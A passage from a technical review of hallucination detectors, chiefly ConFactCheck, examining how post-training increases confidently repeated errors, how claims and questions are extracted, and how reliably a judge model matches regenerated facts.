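The exact size of the increase is uncertain. A second count in the same paper finds 924 confident errors for Qwen3 8B instead of 1,768, and a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. It also shows that the chat format explains only part of the increase, because the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when given plain questions.

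Huang and colleagues then asked each question ten more times to see if the confident errors recurred. The table shows the results for the post-trained models at different temperatures. The last column is the AUROC of a check that measures agreement between Mistral's samples.

| Temperature | Same error recurs, Mistral 7B | Same error recurs, Qwen3 8B | Right answer appears, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Mistral 7B |
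|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 96% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 87% | 4% | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 68% | 72% | 7% | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 50% | 12% | 0.55 |

The main figure, 68.4%, is for Mistral at a temperature of 0.7. At the low temperatures that ConFactCheck relies on, the model repeats nearly all its errors, so ConFactCheck can expose them only by changing the question or the model, neither of which this experiment changed.

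Raising the temperature made the errors vary more but barely improved the AUROC. Presumably the correct answers also became less stable, so disagreement remained a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models' answers and only 0.51 after post-training.

Among confident answers, the entropy of the final probability distribution still separated right from wrong somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. This supports ConFactCheck's idea of looking at probabilities as well as text, but at these scores, catching most errors would also produce many false alarms.

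Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is preferred. The most common method, direct preference optimisation, rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward never stops growing as the gap in likelihood widens, so training keeps widening it even when the model has no knowledge to justify doing so.

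Confident errors increased with each stage of training in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after every stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after the model learned to imitate example answers, 621 after preference training, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Limiting how far preference training could widen the gap reduced Mistral's confident errors compared with the standard method. The reduction was only 2% after one pass through the training data and was largest, at 35%, after eight passes.

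### Rewarding an answer together with its mistakes

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model specific false statements. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one of its illustrations, the model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, withdraws the suggestion and then gives the correct final answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training makes the whole text more likely, including the claim about Arizona.

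They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. Each statement became a multiple-choice question with the false statement and three other options. They tested the model on these questions at several points during training, and calculated a memorisation score:

memorisation score = average recall after the rewarded update − recall just before it

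"Recall", the share of questions on which the model chose its own false statement, rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for rewarded statements. It rose by only 0.17 points for a comparison set of false statements, which came from reasoning about questions that weren't part of the training.

Withdrawing a false statement made almost no difference, with average scores for withdrawn and uncorrected statements within 0.08 points of each other. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, perhaps because the training method rewards a correct answer more when most attempts fail. When "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong options, the models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it after the rewarded update.

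A multiple-choice test shows the model the false statement, and choosing it from a list is much easier than producing it in response to "Where is Mount Everest?" Atmakuru and Goyal say that their scores shouldn't be read as the chance of a hallucination in free text. They use the test only to measure change, and they also measure the probability that the model would write the false statement after the original question, without any options. This probability rose sharply when training rewarded that statement, while the comparison statements had no similar rise.

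This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's own mistakes. It doesn't show that the mistakes become self-consistent errors, because the researchers never repeated an open question to see if the model gave the same answer. Reinforcement learning also can't be the whole explanation, since the Tülu model's confident errors had already increased almost tenfold before it began.

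### Which checks can detect which errors

A model can repeat an error without being confident in it. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors into four types by whether repeated samples agree and whether the model gives its answer a high token probability.

| Type of error | Samples agree? | Token probability | Checks that should detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | High | Comparing samples, or a judge model |
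| Entrenched | Yes | High | Only a judge model with independent training |
| Confabulation | No | Low | Comparing samples, token probabilities, or a judge model |
| Knotted | Yes | Low | Token probabilities, or a judge model |

The judge model in this table assesses whether an answer is true, rather than whether two answers match. ConFactCheck compares answers and examines probabilities, so in principle it could catch every type of error except entrenched ones. Its confidence test is meant to catch knotted errors.

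A model can keep repeating an error without having learned a falsehood. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, it may confidently repeat the most common answer to that kind of question, such as "politician". The answer about Masahito Noto may have a similar origin.

Chauhan tested 15 detectors on Llama 3 8B and two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One test used 500 questions with no known answer, and the models gave confident, made-up answers to 88% to 93% of them. The best detector that compared samples, the best that used token probabilities and the best judge all scored close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59 across the three models. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors scored below 0.5.

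Chauhan attributes this to invented facts that the model repeats confidently, on subjects where the judge has no more information than the model. About 72% of GPT-4o's answers and 71% of Gemini's ended up in the entrenched group, but these figures can't show that the models repeated themselves. For both of these closed models, the measure of agreement was whether the samples matched word for word, and every question scored zero. The sorting procedure then placed all the answers in the two groups whose samples supposedly agree. Llama's figure of 62% is more credible because it came from a measure that did vary.

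The low detection scores don't depend on this sorting. But the right response to an unanswerable question is to decline, so the test mainly measured how well detectors distinguish refusals from invented answers, which is a different task from distinguishing correct dates from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged openly hedged answers more often than confident errors, so part of a detector's score can come from answers whose wording already warns the reader.

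### From small open models to the leading ones

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, partly because researchers can inspect and retrain them. Chauhan also tested the two closed models on questions that do have answers. The table shows the AUROC of the best method that compares samples, on general trivia (TriviaQA) and on questions about entities of varying popularity (PopQA).

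| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Comparing samples worked much worse on the closed models for trivia but better for PopQA. This is probably because strong models answer most popular trivia correctly, so a larger share of their remaining errors are misconceptions that they repeat. On obscure subjects they still have to guess, and the guesses vary. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' finding that confident errors were most common on less popular subjects. But their models were smaller, and even an obscure subject can have an obvious wrong answer.

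The closest evidence on a recent leading model comes from Pawar and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4, in which semantic entropy did little better than guessing. On factual questions about finance and law, comparing the same answers more finely barely helped, which suggests that the answers varied too little.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. The hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis publishes measure how often these models answer when they should decline, but not whether they would repeat a wrong answer. These rates differ widely between the models, so one figure for repeated errors is unlikely to fit them all. Their developers may have also limited overconfidence with methods that the open models lack.

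If the trend that Tan and colleagues found continues, consistency checks will become less useful as models improve and their answers become more reliable. Suppose a small and a large model each write 1,000 facts. Each model makes 100 errors that it repeats when asked again, but the small model makes another 200 that vary, and the large one only 20. Assume also that both models repeat every true fact, which favors the check. Discarding the facts that vary would then raise the share of true facts from 70% to 87.5% for the small model, but only from 88% to about 90% for the large one.

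| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that are true | 70% | 88% |
| Repeated facts that are true | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Errors that the check catches | 67% | 17% |

A repeated fact is slightly more likely to be true if it comes from the large model than from the small one. But the large model's facts were nearly as reliable before the check. A match raises the chance that a fact is true by less than two percentage points for the large model, compared with 17.5 for the small one.

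## Do the extracted facts and questions capture what was claimed?

Estimates of how much evidence a match provides assume that the match is about the claim in the original text. Whether it is depends on two steps that come before judging: choosing what to test and writing a question about it.

### Names and numbers without the claim that connects them

The key facts that ConFactCheck tests are phrases rather than statements. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact that describes a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals, and can be judged true or false without the surrounding text. A key fact such as "1911" doesn't meet this definition because a year on its own is neither true nor false.

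The invented sentence "Marie Curie declined the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" correctly matches the person, the prize and the year. Only the verb is false, because she accepted the prize.

| Key fact | Likely question | Likely answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Who declined the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911? | Marie Curie | 0 |
| Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Which prize did Marie Curie decline in 1911? | Nobel Prize in Chemistry | 0 |
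| 1911 | When did Marie Curie decline the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | 1911 | 0 |

A model trained on the history could reply that Curie accepted the prize. But ConFactCheck's prompt includes the instruction to "only answer the question", and the easiest answer each time is the phrase from the original text. If the model gives those answers with high confidence, the false sentence gets a perfect score.

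Some false claims never become questions. In "The Titanic sank in 1912 because its boilers exploded", the tagger would mark the ship and the year but not the cause, which contains no name or number. "The disease is not contagious" has no key facts, and ConFactCheck gives it no score since its formula divides by the number of key facts. Sawczyn and colleagues' method also extracted no facts from some short sentences, and they gave these a neutral score of 0.5.

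The version of ConFactCheck that selects words by part of speech does slightly better in principle, because it picks proper nouns, numerals and adverbs, and "not" is usually tagged as an adverb in English. But it is hard to write a natural question whose answer is "not", and this version still leaves out verbs like "declined".

Methods that extract whole claims keep this information. The splitting prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) tells the model to preserve negation, quantities and dates, and the method's judge counts a claim as supported only if the evidence matches its relation and its polarity (whether it affirms or denies something). Sawczyn and colleagues extract triples that also include the relation, so other biographies of Curie that say she received the prize would not support the triple (Marie Curie, declined, Nobel Prize in Chemistry).

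### Random words work almost as well

Gupta and colleagues also tried replacing the key facts the tagger marked in each sentence with the same number of randomly chosen words from that sentence. The table shows the AUC-PR.

| Key facts | NQ Open, Llama 3.1 | NQ Open, Qwen2.5 | HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 | WebQA, Llama 3.1 | WebQA, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
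| Parts of speech | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Named entities | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Named entities scored 0.01 or 0.02 higher than random words in five of the six columns and 0.02 lower in the other. Without error ranges, it isn't clear that the tagger helps on these data.

One likely reason is that the answers are short. On NQ Open they contained fewer than three key facts on average, and a randomly chosen word from such an answer is often part of a name. Even when it isn't, the question generator builds a question from the rest of the sentence. In the paper's appendix, the user asks who won the FIFA World Cup in 2022, and one of the generated questions repeats that question word for word. Much of ConFactCheck's success on short answers may come from asking the user's question again.

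The scoring also hides differences between the taggers. Each answer in these three datasets is labeled right or wrong as a whole, so a detector gets credit for flagging any word in a wrong answer. The ablation therefore can't show whether named entities locate the error better than random words do, although locating errors is one of the main advantages claimed for the method. The ablation also left out the WikiBio biographies, whose longer sentences give the tagger more to choose from.

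Verbs and causes could still matter despite this result. When a model gets a trivia question wrong, it usually gives the wrong name or number, which is the kind of error ConFactCheck is designed to find. False claims about why something happened, or whether a treatment works, would be a harder test.

### Questions with more than one right answer

The appendix example ends in a false alarm because the true answer "The FIFA World Cup in 2022 was won by Argentina" gets a score of 2/3.

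| Key fact | Generated question | Regenerated fact | After matching | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFA World Cup | Which tournament did Argentina win in 2022? | FIFA World Cup | 0 | 0 |
| Argentina | Who won the FIFA World Cup in 2022? | Argentina | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | When did Argentina win the FIFA World Cup? | 1978, 1986 and 2022 | 1 | 1 |

The confidence test added the flag on "Argentina", but the flag on "2022" comes from the question. The question generator had to remove the year in order to ask for it, and the year was the only detail that distinguished this victory from the other two. The model's answer is correct and includes 2022.

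The question "When did Argentina win its third World Cup?" would have had a single right answer, but the question generator is given only the sentence, which doesn't indicate that Argentina had won before. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but many ordinary facts have the same form, because people hold several jobs, write several books and win several prizes.

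A question can also fail to identify its subject, as in Gupta and colleagues' example, "Who was the building named after?" The answering model can't identify the building without the original text. Replacing "this building" with its name should prevent the problem, but evidently doesn't always. They say a much larger question generator could help, but would be slow and expensive and wouldn't improve the results much.

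Bouchard and colleagues found the same weakness in questions written by a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One claim they tested was that Katherine Ryan, a comedian, was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, and "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one right answer, but the question contains the claim being tested.

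They suggest asking about a whole sentence instead. If the text lists all of Ryan's professions, the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. Questions about sentences had a higher AUROC than questions about single claims in seven of their ten combinations of model and data set, even though judging sentences was harder for most other methods. But each sentence got two questions and each claim only one, so the extra question may account for part of the improvement.

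### Questions that give too much away

Adding detail to a question makes it more specific, but the detail may be false. Suppose a text contains the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Vienna in 1879", when he was in fact born in Ulm. The question "Where was Albert Einstein born in 1879?" would expose the error. "When was Albert Einstein born in Vienna?" would probably get the answer 1879, which matches. "Who was born in Vienna in 1879?" might get the name of someone else born there that year, and the judge would then flag "Albert Einstein".

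The sentence would score 2/3, which is a useful warning, but one of the two flags is on the wrong phrase. A reader who looked only at the flags might think the text had confused Einstein with someone else. To find the error, the reader would have to compare all three questions and notice that two of them mention Vienna.

At least one question about Einstein leaves out the false detail. In the Curie example, all three questions contain the false verb, so asking about every key fact doesn't help.

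Farquhar and colleagues' rule against mentioning specific facts from the claim makes false premises less common, but it can lead to questions that, like the one about the building, are too vague to have one right answer. A question generator can't reliably avoid both problems without a way to tell which details are true.

### How finely to split a text

Extracting full claims avoids some of these failures, but there is no agreed way to do it. The sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can stay whole or become three facts, about the medal, the event and the year. *Molecular Facts* (2024) uses this example and reports that the average number of claims per biography ranges from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT split 48 of 277 sentences into more claims than human annotators did, and 18 into fewer.

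In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found that FActScore, the share of a text's atomic facts that a source supports, changes with the method used to split the text into facts. If the splitter garbles a true sentence, FActScore counts the garbled claim as an error by the model that wrote the text. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that giving each model a differently worded splitting prompt had created gaps of up to 0.14 in one of the paper's quality scores.

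Splitting can also remove context and leave a claim that still looks complete. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a sentence saying that John Smith argues for government regulation in a podcast on electric vehicles. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that he opposes regulation in health care and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was true.

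*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three ways to extract facts from 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. RefChecker extracts plain triples, VeriScore writes sentences that keep details such as time and place, and the paper's own method, also called TriQua, attaches these details to a triple as separate labels. A language model then judged whether each fact was faithful to the text and whether it made sense on its own.

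| Method | Facts extracted | Faithful to the text | Self-contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 5,198 | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | 10,686 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | 10,032 | 98.5% | 95.4% |

A second judge ranked the methods in the same order. On biographies, all three scored above 97% on both measures, so good scores there may not carry over to more abstract subjects.

Better splitting doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Liu and colleagues also checked short claims against evidence supplied with them. Checking each claim whole gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. This is partly because a split claim fails if any of its parts fails. If a checker accepts each true part 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it accepts a true four-part claim only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

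*MiniCheck* (2024) likewise found that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers, while requiring two to four times as much computation. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes/no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and misdirected the model's reasoning.

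Other results favour splitting claims into parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a claim with several parts isn't split, a checker tends to accept it even if the evidence supports only some of the parts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one data set when each part came with its own evidence. Splitting lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 on another data set, where the parts were noisy and had no evidence of their own.

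All these studies check claims against documents, and splitting is easiest to skip there when the claims are short and the evidence is good. Regeneration is harder to do without splitting, because it needs a question with a short answer. It also depends more on self-contained claims. When Bouchard and colleagues examined 410 extracted claims by hand, 409 were faithful to the text, but 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. A question based on one of those 13 could easily be as vague as the one about the building.

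### Attempts to improve the claims and questions

TriQua's labels are meant to keep context without combining several facts into one. Suppose a text gives the population of France for a particular year, excluding the overseas departments. TriQua stores the population as a triple and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate labels. If only the year is wrong, the other two parts still count as correct. On 157 biographies, scoring the parts separately gave an average error of 0.082 against human scores, compared with 0.092 when each fact passed or failed as a whole.

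*The Warrant Gap* (2026) restores context later in the process. It splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, finds evidence for each part, and scores that evidence against the full claim. A similar step would help with the World Cup example, because a list of years that includes 2022 supports the full sentence even though it doesn't match "2022".

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adjusts how finely the text is split to suit the checker. It found that a checker's confidence closely tracks its accuracy, so the splitter can learn from that confidence without labelled examples. Learning from confidence would be risky for regeneration, because models can be confident about errors they repeat.

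Asking several questions about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did, limits the effect of a single bad question. If one question in six is ambiguous and causes a false mismatch, it contributes only a sixth of the claim's score. But this doesn't help if all six contain the same false premise. It also requires many more answers, since asking three questions about each of 25 key facts would take 75 answers instead of 25.

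How a detector combines the scores of individual facts also affects its accuracy. ConFactCheck averages them, but Sawczyn and colleagues got better results by giving each sentence the score of its most suspicious fact. With their text-comparison variant, this raised the AUC-PR from 0.91 to 0.92 on biographies and from 0.37 to 0.43 on their second data set. Doing the same in ConFactCheck would prevent correct facts from diluting an error, but a single bad question would then be enough to flag a sentence. If each true key fact had a 10% chance of being falsely flagged, independently of the others, a true sentence with five key facts would be flagged 41% of the time.

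A detector could also check its questions before using them. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, trained a model to verify claims by writing questions and answering them from a document. They first had a judge model rate each question's relevance, but it scored almost every question about 0.9, including those only loosely related to the claim. They replaced this rating with a test that removes one question at a time and checks whether the verdict changes. A question scores highest if the verdict is right only when the question is included, and it loses points if the verdict is right only without it.

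They also check each question against five requirements: it must be an actual question, focus on one thing, avoid joining several claims, have a verifiable answer, and mention specific names or things from the claim. "Who was the building named after?" would fail the last requirement. "When did Argentina win the FIFA World Cup?" appears to meet all five, and the sentence it came from does answer it. But the question has more than one correct answer because Argentina has won more than once, and neither the sentence nor the checklist includes that fact.

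## Can the judge tell whether two facts match?

Even when the question is well aimed, ConFactCheck relies on GPT-4.1-mini to decide whether the second answer agrees with the first. Matching answers can be worded differently, as with "UCLA" and "University of California, Los Angeles". A rule loose enough to accept that pair will also accept some pairs that differ in meaning, and a stricter rule will reject some that agree.

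### What the judge model receives

Gupta and colleagues print their prompt for this step. The judge receives a list of pairs, each with an original and a regenerated fact, and must return a list of 0s and 1s of the same length. A 0 means the two facts refer to the same entity, concept or meaning.

The guidance favours matches. The judge should ignore differences in wording, grammar and capital letters, and accept aliases, abbreviations and partial names. It should give a 0, for a match, even if one fact is more specific. It should give a 1, for a mismatch, if the meanings conflict or the pair is clearly unrelated or ambiguous. Four of the five worked examples are matches, such as "Vancouver" and "Vancouver, British Columbia". The only mismatch, Microsoft and Apple, is obvious. None of the examples shows a near miss, such as two dates a year apart.

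The prompt leaves out the questions and the original sentences, so the judge can't check what was asked. Another of the matches pairs "five" with "5 seasons", which is right if the question asked for a number of seasons and wrong if it asked for a number of episodes.

In the worked example in the paper's appendix, a question-answering program cuts both answers down to short phrases before the comparison. The main text and the pseudocode don't mention this step, so it may not have been part of the experiments. Shortening the answers would make them easier to compare, but it could lose a word that matters, for example by turning "before 1952" into "1952".

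### The same pair can match or differ

The judge may treat different facts as the same (a false match), which can hide a hallucination, or treat equivalent facts as different (a false mismatch), which can cast doubt on a true statement.

Each pair in the table below matches under one question but not under another.

| Original fact | Regenerated fact | A question under which they match | A question under which they don't |
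|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 1912 | 1912 | In what year did the Titanic sink? | On what date did the Titanic sink? |
| Quebec | Montreal, Quebec | Which province hosted the 1976 Summer Olympics? | Which city hosted the 1976 Summer Olympics? |
| George W. Bush | George Bush | Who was US president in 2003? | Who was US president in 1991? |
| 1978 and 1986 | 1978, 1986 and 2022 | When did Argentina win the World Cup in the 20th century? | What are all the years in which Argentina has won the World Cup? |

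In the first row, the mildest case, the regenerated year doesn't contradict the full date but leaves the day and month unchecked, so a wrong date for the sinking, such as 15 May 1912, would also pass. In the second row, "Quebec" can mean the province or the city, and the city didn't host the Games. In the third, the president in 1991 was the father, George H. W. Bush. In the fourth, the regenerated list goes beyond what the first question asks but still supports the original years. Under the second question, the original list is incomplete.

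The prompt's rules on specificity and partial names suggest a match for the Titanic and the two presidents, whichever question produced the pair. The rules are unclear for Quebec and the list of years.

The one argument for leniency is that ConFactCheck's confidence test rechecks every match and can overturn it, whereas a mismatch is final. But the test measures how sure the model was of its new answer, not how well that answer fits the old one. If the judge wrongly matches "Montreal" with "Quebec" and the model is certain that Montreal hosted the Games, the test will leave the match in place. The test is therefore weakest when the model confidently gives the right answer and the judge fails to notice that it differs from the old one.

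A judge's mistake can also lead the detector to the correct verdict. If the model repeats a hallucinated fact in different words and the judge wrongly labels the two answers as a mismatch, the detector flags the hallucination by accident. A more accurate judge therefore won't improve the verdict on every fact.

### How often the judge and a person agreed

Gupta and colleagues tested the judge on 25 randomly chosen answers from each of their three question-answering datasets. One person marked whether each pair of facts in those answers matched, and the researchers compared these marks with the judge's.

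They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Dataset | Agreement | Kappa | Implied agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 89.7% | 0.783 | 53% |
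| HotpotQA | 93.2% | 0.845 | 56% |
| WebQA | 89.9% | 0.799 | 50% |

Kappa is above 0.79 throughout according to the paper's text, but its table lists 0.783 for NQ Open. The low values in the last column suggest that the samples contained a fairly even mix of matches and mismatches, so the judge couldn't have reached 90% by accepting nearly everything.

The samples were small, though. Answers on NQ Open had 2.8 key facts on average, so 25 answers would give about 70 pairs and around seven disagreements. With 70 independent pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 80% and 95%.

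The paper also doesn't say whether the person could see the questions. If they couldn't, the person and the judge may have accepted the same doubtful pairs, and their agreement would show only that they read the pairs the same way. The audit left out the WikiBio biographies, which have longer sentences.

The results don't separate false matches from false mismatches. In the invented example below, 40 of 100 pairs differ and 60 match, and each of the three judges is correct 90% of the time.

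| The judge's ten mistakes | Differing pairs flagged (of 40) | Matching pairs flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| All false matches | 30 | 0 |
| Five of each | 35 | 5 |
| All false mismatches | 40 | 10 |

The first judge misses a quarter of the differences, but every difference it flags is real. The third finds every difference, but a fifth of its flags are wrong. A newspaper that wanted to catch every error would prefer the third judge, and someone with little time to check flags would prefer the first.

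If the judge is wrong about 10% of facts and its mistakes are independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 65% of texts containing ten facts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At its 6.8% error rate on HotpotQA, it would make at least one in about half of them.

It is a strong assumption that the judge's mistakes are independent, because the judge handles all the pairs from a text in one call and the same name may appear in several of them. If the mistakes were entirely clustered, an average of one mistake per ten facts would mean that every verdict was wrong in 10% of texts and none was wrong in the rest.

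### Counting shared words instead

For users without access to a judge model, Gupta and colleagues tried a much simpler comparison. It splits both facts into words and measures their overlap:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the original + words in the regenerated fact)

Two facts count as a match if their F1 is above a threshold. F1 is 0 for "UCLA" and "University of California, Los Angeles", which are the same place, but 0.75 for the two conflicting lists of World Cup years, so no threshold can classify both pairs correctly.

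Even so, word overlap did about as well as the judge. The table shows the AUC-PR when Llama 3.1 regenerated the facts.

| Comparison | NQ Open | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, threshold 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.791 | 0.550 |
| Word overlap, threshold 0.6 | 0.659 | 0.796 | 0.556 |
| Word overlap, threshold 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.800 | 0.570 |
| Judge model, matching only | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
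| Judge model, with confidence test | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The strictest threshold did best on all three datasets. At that setting, word overlap scored as high as the judge's matching step or higher, but the differences are too small to mean much.

The paper is unclear about whether the overlap scores include the confidence test. The table's caption describes the thresholds as part of fact alignment, which suggests that the scores don't include it. In that case, the judge added nothing measurable on these datasets. If the scores do include the test, the fair comparison is with the last row, and the judge is ahead by 0.03 to 0.09.

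Two features of the tests make the first reading less surprising. Many answers in these datasets are single names or years, which a model tends to repeat word for word. The scoring also tests whether the detector ranks wrong answers above right ones, and a few false mismatches spread across both right and wrong answers change that ranking very little. A person reading the individual flags would notice these mismatches more. Aliases, abbreviations and rephrased descriptions should also be more common in longer texts, so a judge model should help more there.

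### Comparing answers with tools built for other tasks

Sampling methods face the same problem, since they have to decide which of ten or twenty answers agree. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) divide these methods into a part that compares two answers and a part that turns all the comparisons into a score. They argue that researchers have put most of their effort into the scoring and have used models trained for other tasks to do the comparing.

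They tested three common ways to compare answers, using 1,000 pairs for each test. A good comparison would give a score near 1 to answers that agree and a low score to answers that don't.

| Comparison | Pairs tested | Do they agree? | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 |
| A language model's hidden states | Contradictory answers with the same ending | No | 0.87 |
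| Entailment model | Two correct answers of very different lengths | Yes | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | A correct sentence and the bare answer, such as "Paris" | Yes | 0.27 |

A sentence encoder turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its general meaning. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid" are about the same topic and share nearly all their words, so the encoder gives them similar lists even though they name different cities. Entailment models, which learned from complete sentences written by people, make the opposite mistake and treat a difference in length or form as a difference in meaning.

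The last row is the closest to ConFactCheck, which compares bare phrases. But the test didn't include a general language model prompted as a judge, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini has the same weakness.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for this one purpose. It reads the question together with one answer and produces a list of numbers, and two answers agree to the extent that their lists point in the same direction. For training data, they had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question several times, and a larger model marked every answer as right or wrong. Two right answers to one question should mean the same thing, and a right and a wrong answer should not. Training then reduces this quantity:

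loss = max(0, similarity to a wrong answer − similarity to another right answer + 0.2)

If a right answer has a similarity of 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.6 to another right answer, the loss is 0.5. The loss is 0 when the similarity between the two right answers is at least 0.2 higher than the similarity to the wrong one. The wrong answer often differs from the right one only in the key fact, so the encoder has to learn to tell answers apart by that fact.

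The method assumes that each question has one right answer. If "1978" and "1986" both counted as correct answers to "When did Argentina win the World Cup?", training would teach the encoder to treat the two years as having the same meaning.

Tests of the encoder covered 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images. The encoder improved existing detectors in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and comparing the answers to one question took about 0.03 seconds instead of more than a second.

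Most of the gain came from training on the right task rather than from reading the question. An encoder trained in the same way on the answers alone reached 0.742, compared with 0.759 for the one that also read the question. The difference was small, but it appeared in all 18 combinations. It could be larger for ConFactCheck, because a bare answer such as "1912" doesn't restate its question the way a full sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" largely does.

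The size of the overall gain also depends on how poorly the older comparison method performed. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with an entailment model had an average AUROC of only 0.577 across three models, and the new encoder raised it to 0.840. But *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.76 with an entailment model on the same benchmark, using one of the same three models, Qwen2.5 7B, at the same temperature. The prompt in that study contained ten sample answers that encouraged brief replies. Entailment models may therefore work well enough on short, uniform answers and fail mainly on wordy ones.

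A better comparison also can't find disagreement that isn't there, as with GPT-5.4's answers about finance and law.

### Dates, numbers and refusals

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a comparison that was too strict. A model correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. Some of its sampled answers gave the full date and others only the year. Semantic entropy put the two kinds of answer into separate clusters and wrongly classed the correct answer as a confabulation.

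The judge's prompt here does include the question, and the judge can answer "neutral" as well as "entailment" or "contradiction". The mistake came from requiring each answer to entail the other, since a year doesn't entail a full date. ConFactCheck's lenient prompt would probably have accepted the pair, but it would also accept a wrong day alongside a correct year.

Lamb and colleagues found that entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty" and sometimes match dates that are a day apart. They therefore convert number words to digits and put every date into one format. When they check an answer against a reference, they compare only as much of the date as the reference gives, so if the reference gives only a year, any date in that year counts as correct.

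The same rule would work for ConFactCheck if the original fact replaced the reference. An answer of "1 October 1998" would match an original fact of "1998". But if the original fact were "1 October 1998", the answer would need the same day and month, so "1998" would not confirm it. Ordinary code can apply this rule without a language model.

Lamb and colleagues tested how well an entailment model groups short answers by having Llama 3.1 8B answer 100 questions from Natural Questions ten times each. Claude 4.5 checked the clusters, and the researchers reviewed its judgments by hand. The clustering was 94% accurate. In most of the errors, the entailment model had put differently worded refusals, such as replies that began "I am not sure, but", into separate clusters.

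This fits the low scores that Hoche and colleagues report, because they deliberately picked pairs that differed in length or form, whereas the audit used ordinary short answers. An entailment model made the clusters behind the 94% figure, and the language model only checked them. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, nevertheless cite the figure as evidence that language-model judges group answers reliably.

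Refusals are a problem for ConFactCheck too. If the model replies "I don't know" to a question about a year, the judge will probably report a mismatch, because the reply doesn't refer to the same thing as "1952" and the prompt has no separate rule for refusals. A cautious model could therefore cause many true facts to be flagged by declining to guess. Matta and colleagues label such replies "Unknown" and leave them out of the calculation, so a lack of knowledge isn't counted as a contradiction.

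### Judging a match without judging the truth

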